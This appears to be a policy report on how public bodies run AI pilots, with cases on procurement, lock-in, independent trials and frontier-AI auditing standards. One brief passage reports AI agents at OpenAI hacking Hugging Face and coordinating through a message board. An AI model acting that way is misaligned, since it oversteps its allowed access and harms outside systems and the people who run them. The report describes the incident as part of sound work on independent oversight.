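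The organisers initially kept their choice of company open. AI Leap's *For whom and when* describes plans to test ChatGPT and Google's Gemini, as well as talks with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and others. Students eventually got an app built on ChatGPT Edu, OpenAI's version for education. A team that included the ministry and university researchers adapted it for Estonian schools (GovInsider's *Estonia exercises sovereignty in its ministry-led AI movement for schools*).

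Apolitical's *AI Leap* reports two conditions that the Estonians treated as non-negotiable. OpenAI could not use students' conversations to train the model, and the app had to recognise warning signs in a chat and direct the student to Estonian support services. OpenAI had already promised all ChatGPT Edu customers in 2024 that it would not train on their conversations, so the first condition may have required no change. The link to local support services looks more like a real change, as do the prompts written for Estonian teaching. According to The Innovator's *Focus On AI*, the product's design encourages students to direct their own learning, and Estonian scientists helped to develop it.

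Estonia also planned research, which OpenAI describes as including a 12-month randomised trial with about 20,000 students and a collaboration with the University of Tartu and Stanford University. This is far more ambitious than counting people trained, and it could provide some of the best evidence on chatbots in schools. Its value will depend heavily on which outcomes are measured. The Innovator mentions experiments in Turkey and the Netherlands in which some pupils became so dependent on an AI model that they did worse than their classmates once it was gone. A trial that tested students only while they were using the app would miss this effect.

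The trial may come too late to affect the main decision. At the launch, Estonia said it hoped to add vocational schools and 38,000 more students in September 2026. Twelve months of results would not have been available by then, even if the trial had begun on the day students were first due to get access. The expansion went ahead in the 2026/27 school year. England similarly adopted individual budgets while a trial of them was still running.

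The roll-out could also weaken the trial. In May 2026 the education minister, Kristina Kallas, said that about half of the 20,000 students were using the platform and the rest should join over the summer, according to Fintech Baltic (2026). If the students still waiting were the comparison group, researchers could measure effects over a few months but would struggle to do so over a full year. OpenAI says it is studying learning outcomes together with Estonia, so it also matters whether the universities can publish a disappointing result without the company's consent.

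### A year in the Partnership on AI

Access Now, an international digital rights group, joined the Partnership on AI in about 2019. Large technology companies had set up the partnership in 2016 to develop good practice, and by 2020 it had more than 100 member organisations. Access Now had no product that a company could adapt and no pupils who could take part in a trial. Neither organisation's public account of the membership mentions any payment to Access Now.

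In *Artificial intelligence we just became a member of the Partnership on AI*, Access Now said it wanted to help write evidence-based policies and create ways to hold companies accountable for harm. It already recognised the forum's limits, saying that ethical principles were only a first step and that binding safeguards had to follow.

Access Now resigned from the Partnership in October 2020. In its letter to the Partnership's leaders, it wrote that it had learned from other members but had seen "an increasingly smaller role for civil society". It had not found that the Partnership changed its member companies' attitudes or got them to consult civil society systematically. Access Now also wanted to ban facial recognition and other biometric technology that allows mass surveillance, and it had concluded that the Partnership would never agree.

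Terah Lyons, the Partnership's executive director, replied in VentureBeat's *Access Now resigns from Partnership on AI due to lack of change* (2020). Lyons said that changing an industry takes a long time, that the Partnership had been running programmes for only two years, and that corporate members were already making "incremental choices" because of the Partnership. One example was Facebook and Microsoft taking part in a challenge to detect deepfakes. On facial recognition, Lyons said the Partnership decided case by case where it could have the most impact, and was not always in the best position to take a stance.

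The point about time is fair, because a year is short for negotiating with a whole industry. But a company can join a technical challenge without changing a product, and Lyons declined to name the organisations involved in other examples, so outsiders could not check them. More than half of the members were non-profit, civic or human rights groups, but being in the majority helped them little because the body worked by consensus. Amazon and Microsoft, both members, were among the best-known sellers of facial recognition. They suspended sales of it to US police in June 2020, but they announced this during huge street protests, which probably influenced them more than the Partnership did.

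Access Now had no trial to evaluate, so the nearest thing to a result is its own judgement, which it remained free to publish. It could leave with little disruption to its work, whereas WFP would have to replace a system it uses in most of its logistics.

### Does an endorsement change beliefs or conduct?

The best evidence on company conduct comes from outside AI. The UN Global Compact, launched in 2000, asks companies to support ten principles on human rights, labour, the environment and corruption. Members report their progress, but the UN doesn't verify it. *"Bluewashing" the Firm?* (Berliner and Prakash, 2015) compared members and non-members among nearly 3,000 US companies from 2000 to 2010. Members did worse than non-members on the costly and fundamental aspects of human rights and environmental performance, and improved only on more superficial ones.

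The study shows that a company's membership was a poor guide to its conduct. It doesn't prove that joining made companies behave worse, because those with poor records may have more reason to join, and statistical adjustments cannot completely rule out that explanation. The Compact also differs from Estonia's arrangement, because Estonia asked for particular product features and could see whether it got them.

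There is little evidence on whether an endorsement changes what people believe about AI. Scharowski, Benk and colleagues (2023), in *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI*, interviewed 12 people and surveyed 302. Labels increased people's trust in AI and their stated willingness to use it, especially when the stakes were high, which is also when misplaced trust does the most damage. But a certification label implies that someone has checked the product against a standard, which a union's logo on a training programme does not. The survey could not show whether people would treat the two alike, or whether they would actually use the product. Studies of the UK's financial sandbox measured actual investment but reached different conclusions about whether admission to the sandbox increased it.

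How much a public body's endorsement should influence buyers depends on which products it would refuse. Suppose that half of the products offered to it are good. If it accepts 90% of the good ones and 10% of the bad ones, then 90% of the products that carry its name are good. If the products are free and nobody tests them, it might still accept 90% of the good ones but also 80% of the bad ones. Then only 53% of the products that carry its name are good, barely better than the 50% buyers would get by choosing at random. Buyers who remember the body as strict may still trust its name as much as before.

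### What the partners get in return

Partners can fairly say that staying out would not stop the technology. Students were using ChatGPT before Estonia signed an agreement, and teachers will have to deal with it whether or not their union takes the companies' money. An academy run by the union may also give more honest advice than a course run by a supplier's sales department. WFP depends entirely on voluntary contributions, so free software that makes deliveries cheaper could help it feed more people. A rights group that refuses to meet companies cannot persuade them in private.

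These are good reasons to take part, but they support different kinds of partnership. Money for training helps teachers even if the AFT never influences a chatbot. WFP's savings would be valuable even if Palantir had ignored every request, as long as the savings were real and the data were safe. Access Now had joined mainly to influence companies, so a lack of influence was reason enough to leave.

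Estonia's bargaining position helps explain why it can show the clearest product changes. It was spending its own money and talking to several suppliers, and it could offer OpenAI a whole country's upper secondary schools as an example for others. It also made its demands before students got the app. WFP's critics made theirs just after the agreement was announced, when the agency had already praised the company in public and would have had to admit a mistake to change course.

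## How does a pilot become a permanent deployment?

The World Food Programme's work with Palantir began as a pilot in 2017, and eight years later a leaked audit found no clear plan for ending it. Often nobody decides that a pilot should become permanent. Staff are using the product every day when the trial period ends, and renewing it is easier than removing it. This can happen whether the evaluation was good, bad or missing, although some pilots do end.

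### Why leaving gets more expensive

Suppose the invented housing office keeps its chatbot after the free six months and pays £100,000 a year for it. A rival offers an equally good chatbot for £70,000. To switch, the office would have to move its records, re-enter its rent rules and retrain its staff, at a total cost of £120,000. Over a three-year contract the rival would save it only £90,000, so the office stays. The most that a supplier can charge above a rival's price before the buyer leaves is roughly:

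extra price per year = cost of switching ÷ years of the contract

In this example, the supplier could raise its price to £110,000 without losing the customer, because it can charge up to £40,000 a year more than its rival. If the office had kept its records in a standard format and switching cost only £30,000, the supplier could charge £10,000 a year more.

A pilot makes it harder for the office to switch to another product later. Free licences bring in more users than the office would have paid for, and a change would affect all of them. Engineers connect the product to other systems, often in ways that suit only that product. Staff learn how it works and save their work in it. This work is useful, because a chatbot can't help tenants until it is connected and staff know how to use it. But the office does most of it before knowing what the product will cost.

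Other decisions keep the office from finding out whether it should leave. If it extends the contract without inviting other bids, it never sees the rival's price of £70,000. It may have to extend, because a tender can take longer than a pilot and the phones need answering in the meantime. If the mayor has promised a chatbot in every office by next year, managers will count offices rather than satisfied tenants, and stopping will look like a broken promise. If nobody set an end date or a result that would end the pilot, it can continue without anyone deciding that it should.

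### Microsoft's free year

In 2021, after a series of cyberattacks, the White House asked technology companies to help protect the US government. Microsoft pledged $150 million in technical services. It also gave agencies up to a year's free use of the security features in its most expensive licence and sent consultants to install them. Agencies had resisted that licence for years, partly because it cost nearly 60% more than the one many of them had. According to ProPublica, the Defense Department and many civilian agencies began paying for it after the free period ended.

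Former Microsoft salespeople told ProPublica that this was the aim. They had advised agencies to save money by dropping competitors' security products, which also removed the agencies' alternatives. Three people who worked in sales said a vice-president had asked for forecasts of which Defense Department customers would start paying.

Microsoft replied that it had answered an urgent government request and that agencies were free to choose other suppliers. Most of the former employees spoke anonymously, but their explanation and the company's could both be true. Agencies may have needed the protection and then found it too costly to switch. The licences were for security software rather than AI, but another ProPublica article presents the episode as a warning about the cheap AI deals that followed.

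### AI assistants for a dollar

The US General Services Administration (GSA) negotiates purchases for federal agencies. In August 2025 it announced that each agency could have ChatGPT for a year for $1 (GSA, 2025). Six days later it announced that Anthropic was offering Claude for the same price, with technical help to build it into agencies' work (GSA, 2025). Google's Gemini cost 47 cents per agency. xAI's Grok cost 42 cents, in a deal that GSA (2025) described as having its lowest price and longest term to date.

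Officials also treated these purchases as a trial. Laura Stanton, a senior GSA official, later said that agencies had wanted to try new technologies before committing to a lengthy purchase. By May 2026 agencies had placed more than 120 orders, which made AI tools available to about 3.4 million people, according to FedScoop's *OneGov AI deals are ending* (2026). That figure counts everyone with access, whether or not they used the tools. OpenAI put its own users at just over 1 million across federal, state and local government.

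FedScoop reported in August that the three most popular deals were close to expiry with no public plan for what would follow. The companies then took different approaches:

| Product | Introductory price per agency | What replaced it |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | $1 | From October 2026, payment by use at 50% off, until the end of 2028 |
| Claude | $1, extended to the end of October 2026 | Payment by use at 40% off |
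| Gemini | $0.47 | Same price, extended twice, now until 28 February 2027 |

GSA announced the OpenAI terms, which set no minimum order, and MeriTalk reported when they end. *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts* (Wilkinson, 2026) gives the Claude terms, and *Google again extends GSA OneGov deal for Gemini* (Will, 2026) covers the Gemini extension.

A simple example shows what the change could mean. Suppose an agency has 10,000 staff, each of whom uses $10 worth of ChatGPT a month at list price. It paid $1 for the first year. With the 50% discount it would pay:

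10,000 × $10 × 12 × 0.5 = $600,000 a year

If staff then start using AI agents and their usage doubles, the bill rises to $1.2 million, the undiscounted price of the original usage. Wilkinson cites analysts at Gartner and Forrester who warn that such bills are hard to predict and that a few heavy users can account for much of the cost.

Paying by use also helps a buyer worried about lock-in, because an agency with no minimum order can stop whenever it likes or split its tasks between ChatGPT and Claude. Habit may keep it from doing either. Jessica Tillipman, an expert on government purchasing at George Washington University, told a webinar that most people stay with a product because moving is "such a pain". She also argues that agencies had the most bargaining power before their staff came to rely on the tools, and that they should have used it to settle future prices.

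GSA credits the AI deals with $1.4 billion in savings, or about $400 for each of the 3.5 million employees with access. If this figure is the difference between the promotional and normal prices, the saving is real only for agencies that would otherwise have paid the normal price. Many would probably have bought fewer licences or none. It is too early to know whether staff will use the assistants less now that agencies pay for each request.

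### The health department and Claude

The US health department had given all its staff access to ChatGPT and Claude by December 2025, according to FedScoop's *HHS rolls out Claude departmentwide*. Two months later, after a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon, the Trump administration ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. At least three other civilian bodies, including the Energy Department's laboratories and NASA, were using or piloting Claude at the time, according to Axios' *These federal agencies may have a Claude problem now* (2026). The law firm Goodwin (2026) reported that GSA removed Anthropic from its main purchasing scheme.

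The health department switched Claude off. One employee at the Food and Drug Administration, which is part of the department, said that this would "basically wipe out 18 months of efforts" (NOTUS, *HHS Tells Employees to Stop Using Anthropic’s Claude*). The agency began moving Elsa, its internal chatbot, from Claude to Gemini. The order came from a political dispute, and no evaluation had found Claude worse than Gemini at the agency's work. In August, a judge in California called the Pentagon's action against Anthropic "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*), but the wider legal battle continues.

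By October the department was using Claude again, and the $1 deal was about to end. The department announced that it would give Anthropic an interim contract without competition, saying it needed "continuity of the existing Claude deployment" and only Claude could meet its needs. The needs it listed included chat, drafting and summarising documents. Tillipman told Alder (2026, *HHS to make sole-source award to Anthropic ahead of broader AI competition*) that these were fairly general chatbot services and that the notice looked like an admission of dependence.

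The department's claim is hard to accept for drafting and summaries, because ChatGPT can also do them and staff had managed without Claude for part of the year. The claim is more plausible for applications that staff had built around Claude. A short contract would be a reasonable way to keep those applications running if the department soon holds the open competition it has promised.

### Palantir and the English health service

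Palantir's largest deal with the National Health Service (NHS) in England also began with a nominal price. In March 2020 the company agreed to run a store of Covid-19 data for £1, using its Foundry software. UKAuthority's *NHS England awards new contract to Palantir* describes this first stage as a trial. The arrangements that followed were:

| Start | Arrangement | Value | Competition |
|---|---|---|---|
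| March 2020 | Emergency work on the Covid-19 data store | £1 | Emergency appointment |
| June 2020 | Four-month extension | £1 million | Extension of the first deal |
| December 2020 | Two-year contract | Up to £23.5 million | Bought through a framework, with no published tender |
| June 2023 | One-year transition and exit contract | £25 million | Went to the existing supplier |
| November 2023 | Federated Data Platform, for up to seven years | Up to £330 million | Open tender |

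The first two sums come from Digital Health's *NHSX chief met Palantir to discuss data deals months before Covid-19*. The official notice on Contracts Finder (2020) confirms the third, which press reports usually round to £23 million. A framework is a list of government-vetted suppliers from which buyers can choose directly or through a small competition. This framework did not require a published tender, according to Digital Health's *Palantir awarded £23m deal to continue work on NHS Covid-19 Data Store* (2020). The health service later extended the contract to June 2023.

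Palantir and NHS leaders were in contact before the £1 deal. Emails obtained by the Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2021) show that Palantir's UK head hosted a dinner in July 2019 for the chair of NHS England, the body that runs the service. The chair wrote afterwards to thank him and invited the company to suggest ways to help organise NHS data. The emails suggest that NHS leaders already had Palantir in mind as a supplier when the pandemic came, though they don't show that anyone promised it a contract.

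The fourth contract shows how hard it can be to leave a temporary system. The Covid-19 store had become part of everyday work, and NHS England needed a year of support to move its critical products to whichever company won the new platform. NHS England's notice is titled *Palantir Foundry Transition & Exit Contract*, but Palantir led the group that won, so the health service moved from one Palantir arrangement to another.

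The largest contract was also the one with the most competition. NHS England's *Contract explainer* says that any eligible supplier could bid and that several assessors scored the bids against fixed criteria. But Palantir had by then spent more than three years learning how NHS data worked, so a rival would have had to match that knowledge or offer enough to make up for it. The result is consistent with Palantir having either the best product or the best starting position.

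Sources also disagree about the contract's value. *UK to end Palantir's NHS contract in 2029, not now* (Stan, 2026) gives it as up to £330 million, while the MP Martin Wrigley put it at close to £500 million in an April 2026 debate (Parallel Parliament, 2026). One figure may include items that the other leaves out, such as tax or other suppliers' work.

### A break clause that nobody used

The platform connects data held in different places, for example to help hospitals schedule operations. NHS England had tried to make sure it could leave the platform. The contract committed it to only three years, until March 2027, with optional extensions of two years, one year and one year. NHS England can export its data at any time, owns the model that describes how its data fit together, and has trained its own staff to build on the platform. But Palantir keeps the rights to Foundry, so NHS England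 would have to rebuild anything that depends on Foundry if it moved to another platform.

Ministers also set targets for uptake. The programme aimed for 85% of hospital trusts to adopt the platform by March 2026, according to Parallel Parliament's *NHS Trusts* (2026). Every provider is expected to have joined by 2028/29, according to another answer to MPs in Parallel Parliament's *NHS* (2026). The government says it has not formally made the platform compulsory (minister's answer in Parallel Parliament's *NHS England*, 2026), but hospital managers may see little difference between these targets and a requirement.

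*UK reviewing Palantir’s NHS contract amid pressure to use break clause* (Reuters, 2026) reported in June 2026 that the government was reviewing the deal. Two parliamentary committees had called for the contract to end, and *Palantir’s controversial NHS contract* (Marsden, 2026) described MPs and doctors who doubted that the platform worked well or was worth its price. In July 2025 the government's own project assessors had rated the programme "green", but that rating concerned whether delivery was on track.

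On 16 November the health minister, James Frith, announced a two-year extension of the contract, to 2029. He called the extension "a bridge, not the destination" and warned against dependence on any single technology. Imperial College London is leading an independent review of the platform, but it will not finish until 2029, too late to inform the extension and perhaps the choice of a replacement.

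The timetable for leaving is tight. The tender will begin in the second half of 2027 and should take 18 months. If it starts in July, the government will choose a supplier around the end of 2028, about three months before the contract expires. If it starts in December, the government will not choose one until after the contract expires. The last hospitals could be joining the platform just as the health service prepares to replace it. Two one-year extensions remain available, so a delay could keep Palantir in place until March 2031. Frith did not say whether the company may bid for the new contract.

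The legal campaign group Foxglove welcomed the end date but objected that ministers could have ended the deal now (Hegarty, 2026, *Government announces FDP contract to end in 2029*). *One end date is not an exit* (EuropeanPowell, 2026) reports that Foxglove also says the contract obliges Palantir to provide up to 24 months of support after it ends. If so, the government could have used the 2027 break clause and kept the service running while it chose a successor. Palantir would have kept the work for a while, but the health service would have been negotiating with a supplier it had already decided to leave.

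### Facial recognition in London

London's Metropolitan Police tested live facial recognition ten times between 2016 and 2019. Cameras scan the faces of passers-by, and software from the Japanese company NEC alerts officers when a face resembles one on a watchlist. Pete Fussey and Daragh Murray, of the University of Essex, observed the last six tests and published *Independent Report on the London Metropolitan Police Service's Trial of Live Facial Recognition Technology* in July 2019.

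Of the 42 alerts examined, officers judged 16 not credible and lost four people in the crowd. They stopped the other 22 people, of whom the system had identified eight correctly and 14 wrongly. The police preferred to count false alerts as a share of all the faces scanned, which gave an error rate of about one in 1,000. Both figures can be correct, because the first describes the chance that an alert is right and the second the chance that an innocent passer-by sets one off.

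Fussey and Murray also thought it highly possible that a court would find the tests unlawful, because no law specifically authorised them. They criticised the trial's design, which had a plan for measuring the software's accuracy but no clear plan for finding out whether it was useful to the police. In January 2020, six months after the report, the force announced that it would start using the technology operationally.

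The rules and the software did change. In August 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled that South Wales Police had used facial recognition unlawfully, partly because officers had too much freedom to decide whom to look for and where. London's police published rules on both. In 2023 the National Physical Laboratory, the UK's measurement institute, tested newer NEC software for the two forces. At the recommended setting, the software found 89% of the people on the watchlist and wrongly flagged about one passer-by in 6,000 when the list held 10,000 faces. It showed no statistically significant difference between ethnic groups at that setting, but at lower settings it wrongly flagged Black people more often.

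This was good evidence that the software had become more accurate. The force then expanded its use, announcing in July 2025 an increase from four deployments a week to as many as ten. It reported 962 arrests in the year to September 2025, with ten false alerts from more than three million faces. Those results are far better than the ones Fussey and Murray saw. But without a comparison group, the number of arrests doesn't show how many of those people officers would have found anyway, or what the same officers could have achieved with other work.

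### Pilots that ended

In 2013 Kent Police became the first British force to use PredPol, an American program that predicts where crimes will happen. It let the contract, worth about £100,000 a year, end in 2018. A senior officer said that the program had a good record of predicting where crime was likely, but that the force had found it harder to show that this had reduced crime. Kent therefore applied the kind of test that Fussey and Murray had wanted in London.

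MD Anderson Cancer Center, a public hospital in Texas, hired IBM in 2012 to adapt its Watson AI system to recommend cancer treatments. The first contract was worth $2.4 million, but the hospital extended it 12 times and paid IBM $39.2 million in all. University of Texas auditors reported in 2016 that the whole project had cost more than $62 million. They criticised how the hospital had bought the system but did not examine the quality of Watson's advice. The hospital let the contract expire without using the system to treat patients outside the pilots. By then, the hospital had also moved to new patient-record software, which the system had not been updated to work with.

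In early 2024 Australia's corporate regulator had Amazon Web Services test whether an AI model could summarise submissions to a parliamentary inquiry. Assessors who had not been told which summaries came from the model gave its summaries 47% of the available marks and the human ones 81%. The regulator did not use the model in its regulatory work. The test lasted about five weeks, so nobody had come to depend on the model. The British trade department faced a harder decision when it withdrew its Copilot licences after a pilot, because some users had grown attached to them.

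### What decided each case?

Trial results seem to have decided whether the pilots in Kent and Australia became permanent. In London, the police went ahead despite critical findings about their trial, though better software later strengthened their case. The US health department stopped using Claude for political reasons, and its return owed more to a change in politics and to existing work than to any published evaluation. Contract terms mattered most for the NHS platform. They gave ministers a chance to leave the contract, but ministers chose not to.

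Whether a buyer ends a pilot seems to depend more on how much its staff rely on the system than on how much it has spent. Kent's contract was small, and the Australian test was smaller still, which fits the idea that cheap pilots are easier to stop. But MD Anderson ended a project that had cost roughly as much as the NHS had paid Palantir by mid-2023, about £50 million by an analyst's estimate that UKAuthority cites. MD Anderson could probably stop because its doctors were not relying on Watson for everyday care, whereas NHS staff were using Foundry.

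These few well-known cases can't show how often pilots continue after a bad evaluation, because small pilots that end quietly rarely leave a public report. Some of the products also improved while the public body was deciding, so continuing despite an old bad result may have been correct.

### When continuing is the sensible choice

Defenders of renewal point out that a public body shouldn't replace a tool that works just to prove that it can. Switching takes staff away from patients or tenants and may introduce new mistakes. The housing office in the example is right to stay with its supplier if the rival would save £90,000 and switching would cost £120,000. Frith made a similar case for continuity when the government extended Palantir's contract.

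This is a good argument about the next contract, but a body is still at fault if it let the cost of switching grow to £120,000 when better planning could have kept it at £30,000. The argument also doesn't show that the product works well enough, because staff might miss a tool that does little for the public.

To tell a sensible renewal from lock-in, a buyer needs recent evidence about results, such as a comparison of similar patients treated over the same period at hospitals with and without the NHS platform. It also needs a real offer from a competitor, with the cost of switching listed separately. If the current supplier would win even without counting that cost, renewing is a choice of the better product. If it would win only because of that cost, staying may still be right for now, but the buyer is locked in and should use part of the next contract to reduce the cost of switching.

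If a supplier charges an existing customer much more than a new one for the same service, it probably knows that the customer can't easily leave. A practice move to another supplier is better evidence of whether a customer can leave than a promise in a contract. NHS England says that it can export its data at any time, and it could test this by having one hospital run a few of its services on another company's software before the tender begins.

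The US health department had an unplanned test of this kind when it switched Claude off. Presumably some work moved easily to ChatGPT or Gemini and some stopped. If the department recorded which work moved and which stopped, it would know how much of its interim contract it needs.

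## Which conditions keep a joint trial independent?

Bad terms in a trial agreement can stop a public body from learning anything or from telling anyone what it learns. Good terms don't guarantee that it will act on the results, as the unused break clause in NHS England's contract with Palantir shows. The agreement needs to protect each of the six decisions in the invented city's chatbot trial separately: the outcome, the sites and comparison group, the money, the data, publication and what happens after the trial.

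The six conditions below are listed from best to least supported by evidence. Most of this evidence shows how much harm a bad arrangement does. There seems to be no study comparing joint trials that had a particular clause with similar trials that lacked it, so the conclusion that these conditions would prevent the harm is partly inference.

### Sites and comparison groups

Allcott's energy trials and Bold's experiment in Kenyan schools provide the strongest evidence for this condition, because their results depended on where a programme ran or who managed it.

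The city's agreement could require the evaluator to choose by lot which 12 of the 24 housing offices get the chatbot. The other 12 would keep only the telephone line until the evaluation is published. The supplier could object to an office only in writing and before the draw, and the final report would list its objections.

A supplier can weaken this clause without breaking it. The supplier might object to every office with an old computer system, and those offices may also have the poorest tenants. It might also send engineers to the 12 chatbot offices every day, so the agreement should limit support to what the city will later pay for. The comparison group can also get the product by accident. In the Kenyan clinic trial, a software error briefly gave some comparison clinicians access to AI Consult. Agweyu and colleagues caught the error quickly and recorded 45 violations.

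Neither Allcott nor Bold tested who should choose the sites. An independent evaluator could also choose badly, so selecting sites at random is safer than relying on anyone's judgement.

### Who pays

Oostrom's comparison of psychiatric drug trials shows how much a manufacturer's involvement can favour its product. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat that tested a remedy for a similar problem. Factories there normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. The researchers instead assigned auditors to some factories at random, paid them from a central pool and had some of their readings checked. Those auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories then polluted less. Because the researchers made several changes at once, the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of payment.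 Measuring smoke also takes less judgement than evaluating a chatbot.

The city could copy the main idea by having the supplier pay a fixed sum, before the trial starts, into an account controlled by the city's auditor, who would then appoint the evaluator. A fixed fee is not enough if the supplier appoints the evaluator. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for outside checks on the most advanced AI developers, points out that an evaluator may still believe that future work or access depends on a favourable report. It cites a benchmark from other fields, where getting more than 10% or 15% of annual fees from one client can threaten a firm's independence.

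Companies can easily get round a rule about money by giving gifts in kind. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit led by Miles Brundage, refuses cash from leading AI companies and their executives but accepts credits for using models from six companies, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). METR has a similar policy and calls the free tokens it uses "significant". Both policies are defensible, because a tester has to run the model. But an agreement should require the report to list every free licence, credit and hour of staff time with its market value. The Kenyan trial's paper disclosed OpenAI's credits to Penda but not their value, so readers cannot tell whether the gift was trivial.

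### A primary outcome fixed in advance

The manufacturers' advantage in Oostrom's data shrank after medical journals began to require preregistration. This suggests that preregistration helped, though other things may have changed in the same years. The two Kenyan studies are a smaller example of why it matters. Their headline results differed mainly because the researchers chose different primary outcomes.

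A good clause specifies one outcome, who will measure it and when, and how large a difference would justify buying the product. The city would publish all this before the first tenant uses the chatbot, and would date and explain any later change. The Kenyan trial's registry number begins with 202502, which suggests it was registered in February 2025, two months before the first patient enrolled. Agweyu and colleagues also published their protocol and analysis plan.

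A supplier can evade the preregistration clause by proposing a vague outcome, such as "better tenant experience", or by naming ten outcomes and later stressing the one that improved. It can also keep an awkward question out of the plan. In 2026 METR researchers spent six days at OpenAI investigating an incident in which the company's AI agents hacked Hugging Face, and reconstructed the agents' message board from about 1,300 transcripts. But according to MINT Research, the scope they had agreed with OpenAI excluded how the behaviour arose during training. Preregistration would not have fixed that exclusion, so an agreement should publish the questions that either side has ruled out, with the reason.

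When the outcome that matters is too hard to measure, a public body can reasonably preregister a process outcome, as long as it doesn't later describe the result as a benefit to patients. Agweyu and colleagues, for example, say it is still an open question which primary outcome suits a general-purpose tool in primary care, because measures for a single disease miss most of its possible value and deaths are too rare.

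### The right to publish

Oostrom traced most of the manufacturers' advantage to unpublished trials, which suggests that a right to publish is valuable. The support is indirect, because Oostrom studied which trials were published, not what their contracts allowed.

The city's evaluator should be able to publish on a stated date, whatever the result. The supplier could have 30 days to correct factual errors and request deletions. It could ask to delete only tenants' personal details, unfixed security flaws and specific trade secrets. The report would mark each deletion, and someone outside both organisations would settle disputes. Deleted material would become public after a year unless the supplier showed that it was still sensitive.

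Several of these terms have precedents or supporters. METR, for example, has the right to disclose Anthropic's redactions. Brundage and colleagues recommend arbitration for disputes over redactions, and want the auditor to attest that any summary a company publishes is fair. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) says its Canadian counterpart has argued for maximum transparency, withholding only sensitive material such as data on biological hazards or details of how to defeat a model's safeguards. This exception is much narrower than Anthropic's right to remove any non-public information.

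The one-year limit is supported only by argument. A training method that would help a competitor today will probably be out of date in a year, so the company would lose little by releasing it then.

Even a strong right to publish fails if nobody knows that a trial took place, which was a risk in METR's pilot with four AI companies. The trial agreement should be public from the first day, so that outsiders would notice if no report appeared.

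### Access to raw data

An evaluator who sees only a supplier's summary cannot check it. In its review of Anthropic's August risk report, for example, METR could criticise the public wording only because it had read the private version. There is little evidence on how often full access changes a trial's conclusion, perhaps because the need for access seems too obvious to test.

Besides the full conversation logs, the city would need a record of every change to the product. Brundage and colleagues report that evaluators have had to deal with very low request limits, updates in the middle of an evaluation, and providers that switched to a weaker model without notice when their systems were overloaded. An evaluator who doesn't know about such a switch will publish the weaker model's score as if it belonged to the product they meant to test.

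Companies usually refuse access on grounds of privacy or trade secrets, and either can be a good reason. The Kenyan researchers dealt with privacy by promising to put anonymised data in a public repository within 12 months of publication. The release will include clinicians' notes, the AI's advice and patients' outcomes for the 2,000 visits that experts reviewed in depth, and the code needed to repeat the analysis. Until then, other researchers can apply for access. PATH, the trial's sponsor, is one of the two bodies that review applications, so a critic of the trial might prefer to wait for the public version.

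AVERI and Google have tried a technical way to protect trade secrets. In 2026 AVERI tested a small Google model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, with safety questions that Google could not see, while AVERI could not see the model's inner workings. After both sides approved the program that would run, the encrypted model and questions went into a sealed area of a Google computer, and only AVERI could decrypt the answers. MINT Research reports that the method adds less than 5% to the computing needed, although the legal agreements and code checks took a lot of work. The protection was incomplete because AVERI could not inspect all the code and Google's own services helped to certify the sealed area.

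AVERI gave Google a confidential report, and neither published a safety score. That is understandable for a pilot that tested the method, but it shows that the public may get no result even when an evaluator has secure access.

### Stopping and buying

The evidence is weakest for what should happen after a trial. The rule against stopping at the first good result has a mathematical basis. The rest is supported only by common sense and by cases such as Kent Police letting its PredPol contract end. A manager who has championed a chatbot for six months will find it hard to reject, but nobody seems to have measured whether a separate buyer makes better decisions.

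The city could agree to switch the chatbot off on a named date unless the council votes to keep it, and not to keep it if fewer tenants get a usable answer from it than by telephone. The manager who ran the trial would give evidence to the council but not sign the purchase. If the council wanted a chatbot, it would hold an open tender and give every bidder the trial's results, so that the supplier had no private advantage.

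The usual way around these terms is an extension "to avoid disruption", so the telephone line has to stay open. A tender can also include a requirement that only the current supplier meets. A politician can make the arrangement irrelevant by announcing a roll-out before the results are in, as happened with England's individual budgets.

The Kenyan trial had a sensible stopping arrangement. An independent safety board reviewed data on the first 1,000 patients and could recommend ending the trial if the tool seemed to cause harm. The trial had no rule for stopping early if the tool seemed to work, so the researchers were not tempted to stop when chance made the results look good.

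### Rules that already exist

The World Health Organization (WHO) has detailed rules for working with companies, charities, foundations and universities in its Framework of Engagement with Non-State Actors, which its member states adopted in 2016. WHO staff must examine a possible partner's interests and assess the risks before agreeing to work with it, and WHO lists its partners in a public register. Partners may not use WHO's name or emblem for promotion. WHO may not take money for a project from a company with a direct commercial interest in the project's outcome.

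Clinical trials are an exception to that last rule. A company may help to pay for a WHO trial of its own product if WHO requested the research and it is important for public health. WHO's involvement must also be necessary for the trial to happen at all or to meet accepted standards. WHO must then control how the trial is run and what is published from it.

The Pan American Health Organization has also adopted the framework. However, the framework does not bind the health ministries of the countries that voted for it, and it does not cover other UN agencies, such as the World Food Programme in its work with Palantir.

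Medical journals' rules cover many more trials. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, whose recommendations many journals follow, asks authors to disclose support for the study and relevant financial ties from the previous three years. It tells them to avoid agreements that let a sponsor limit their access to the data or their freedom to publish. Its members require researchers to register a trial by the time the first patient enrols.

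CONSORT-AI, published in 2020, adds 14 items to the standard checklist for reporting trials. Researchers must state which version of an AI product they tested, what information it needed, how people used its output and how they analysed its errors. The Kenyan trial followed CONSORT-AI, which two of its authors, Xiaoxuan Liu and Alastair Denniston, had helped to write. The researchers published the GPT-4o release they used, its settings and the full instructions that Penda gave the model. But the checklist covers only reporting, so a trial with a trivial primary outcome can comply fully. An evaluation that a government department publishes on its own website need not follow any of these journal rules.

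For tests of advanced AI models, the nearest equivalent is a standard called AEF-1. The AI Evaluator Forum, a network of independent testers, planned to release it at a launch event, according to Transluce's *AI Evaluator Forum*. METR (2025), whose staff contributed, says it covers independence, access and transparency. As Brundage and colleagues summarise it, payment must not depend on the result, and evaluators must disclose conflicts of interest, including financial dependence, and be free to choose their methods and criteria for success. An assessment should also state who carried it out, what it covered, and any limits on access or publication.

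The forum's eight founding members, none of them an AI developer, include METR, AVERI, the research organisation RAND and SecureBio. A shared standard helps them resist a developer that says a rival tester would accept weaker terms, but it binds only developers that sign an agreement containing it.

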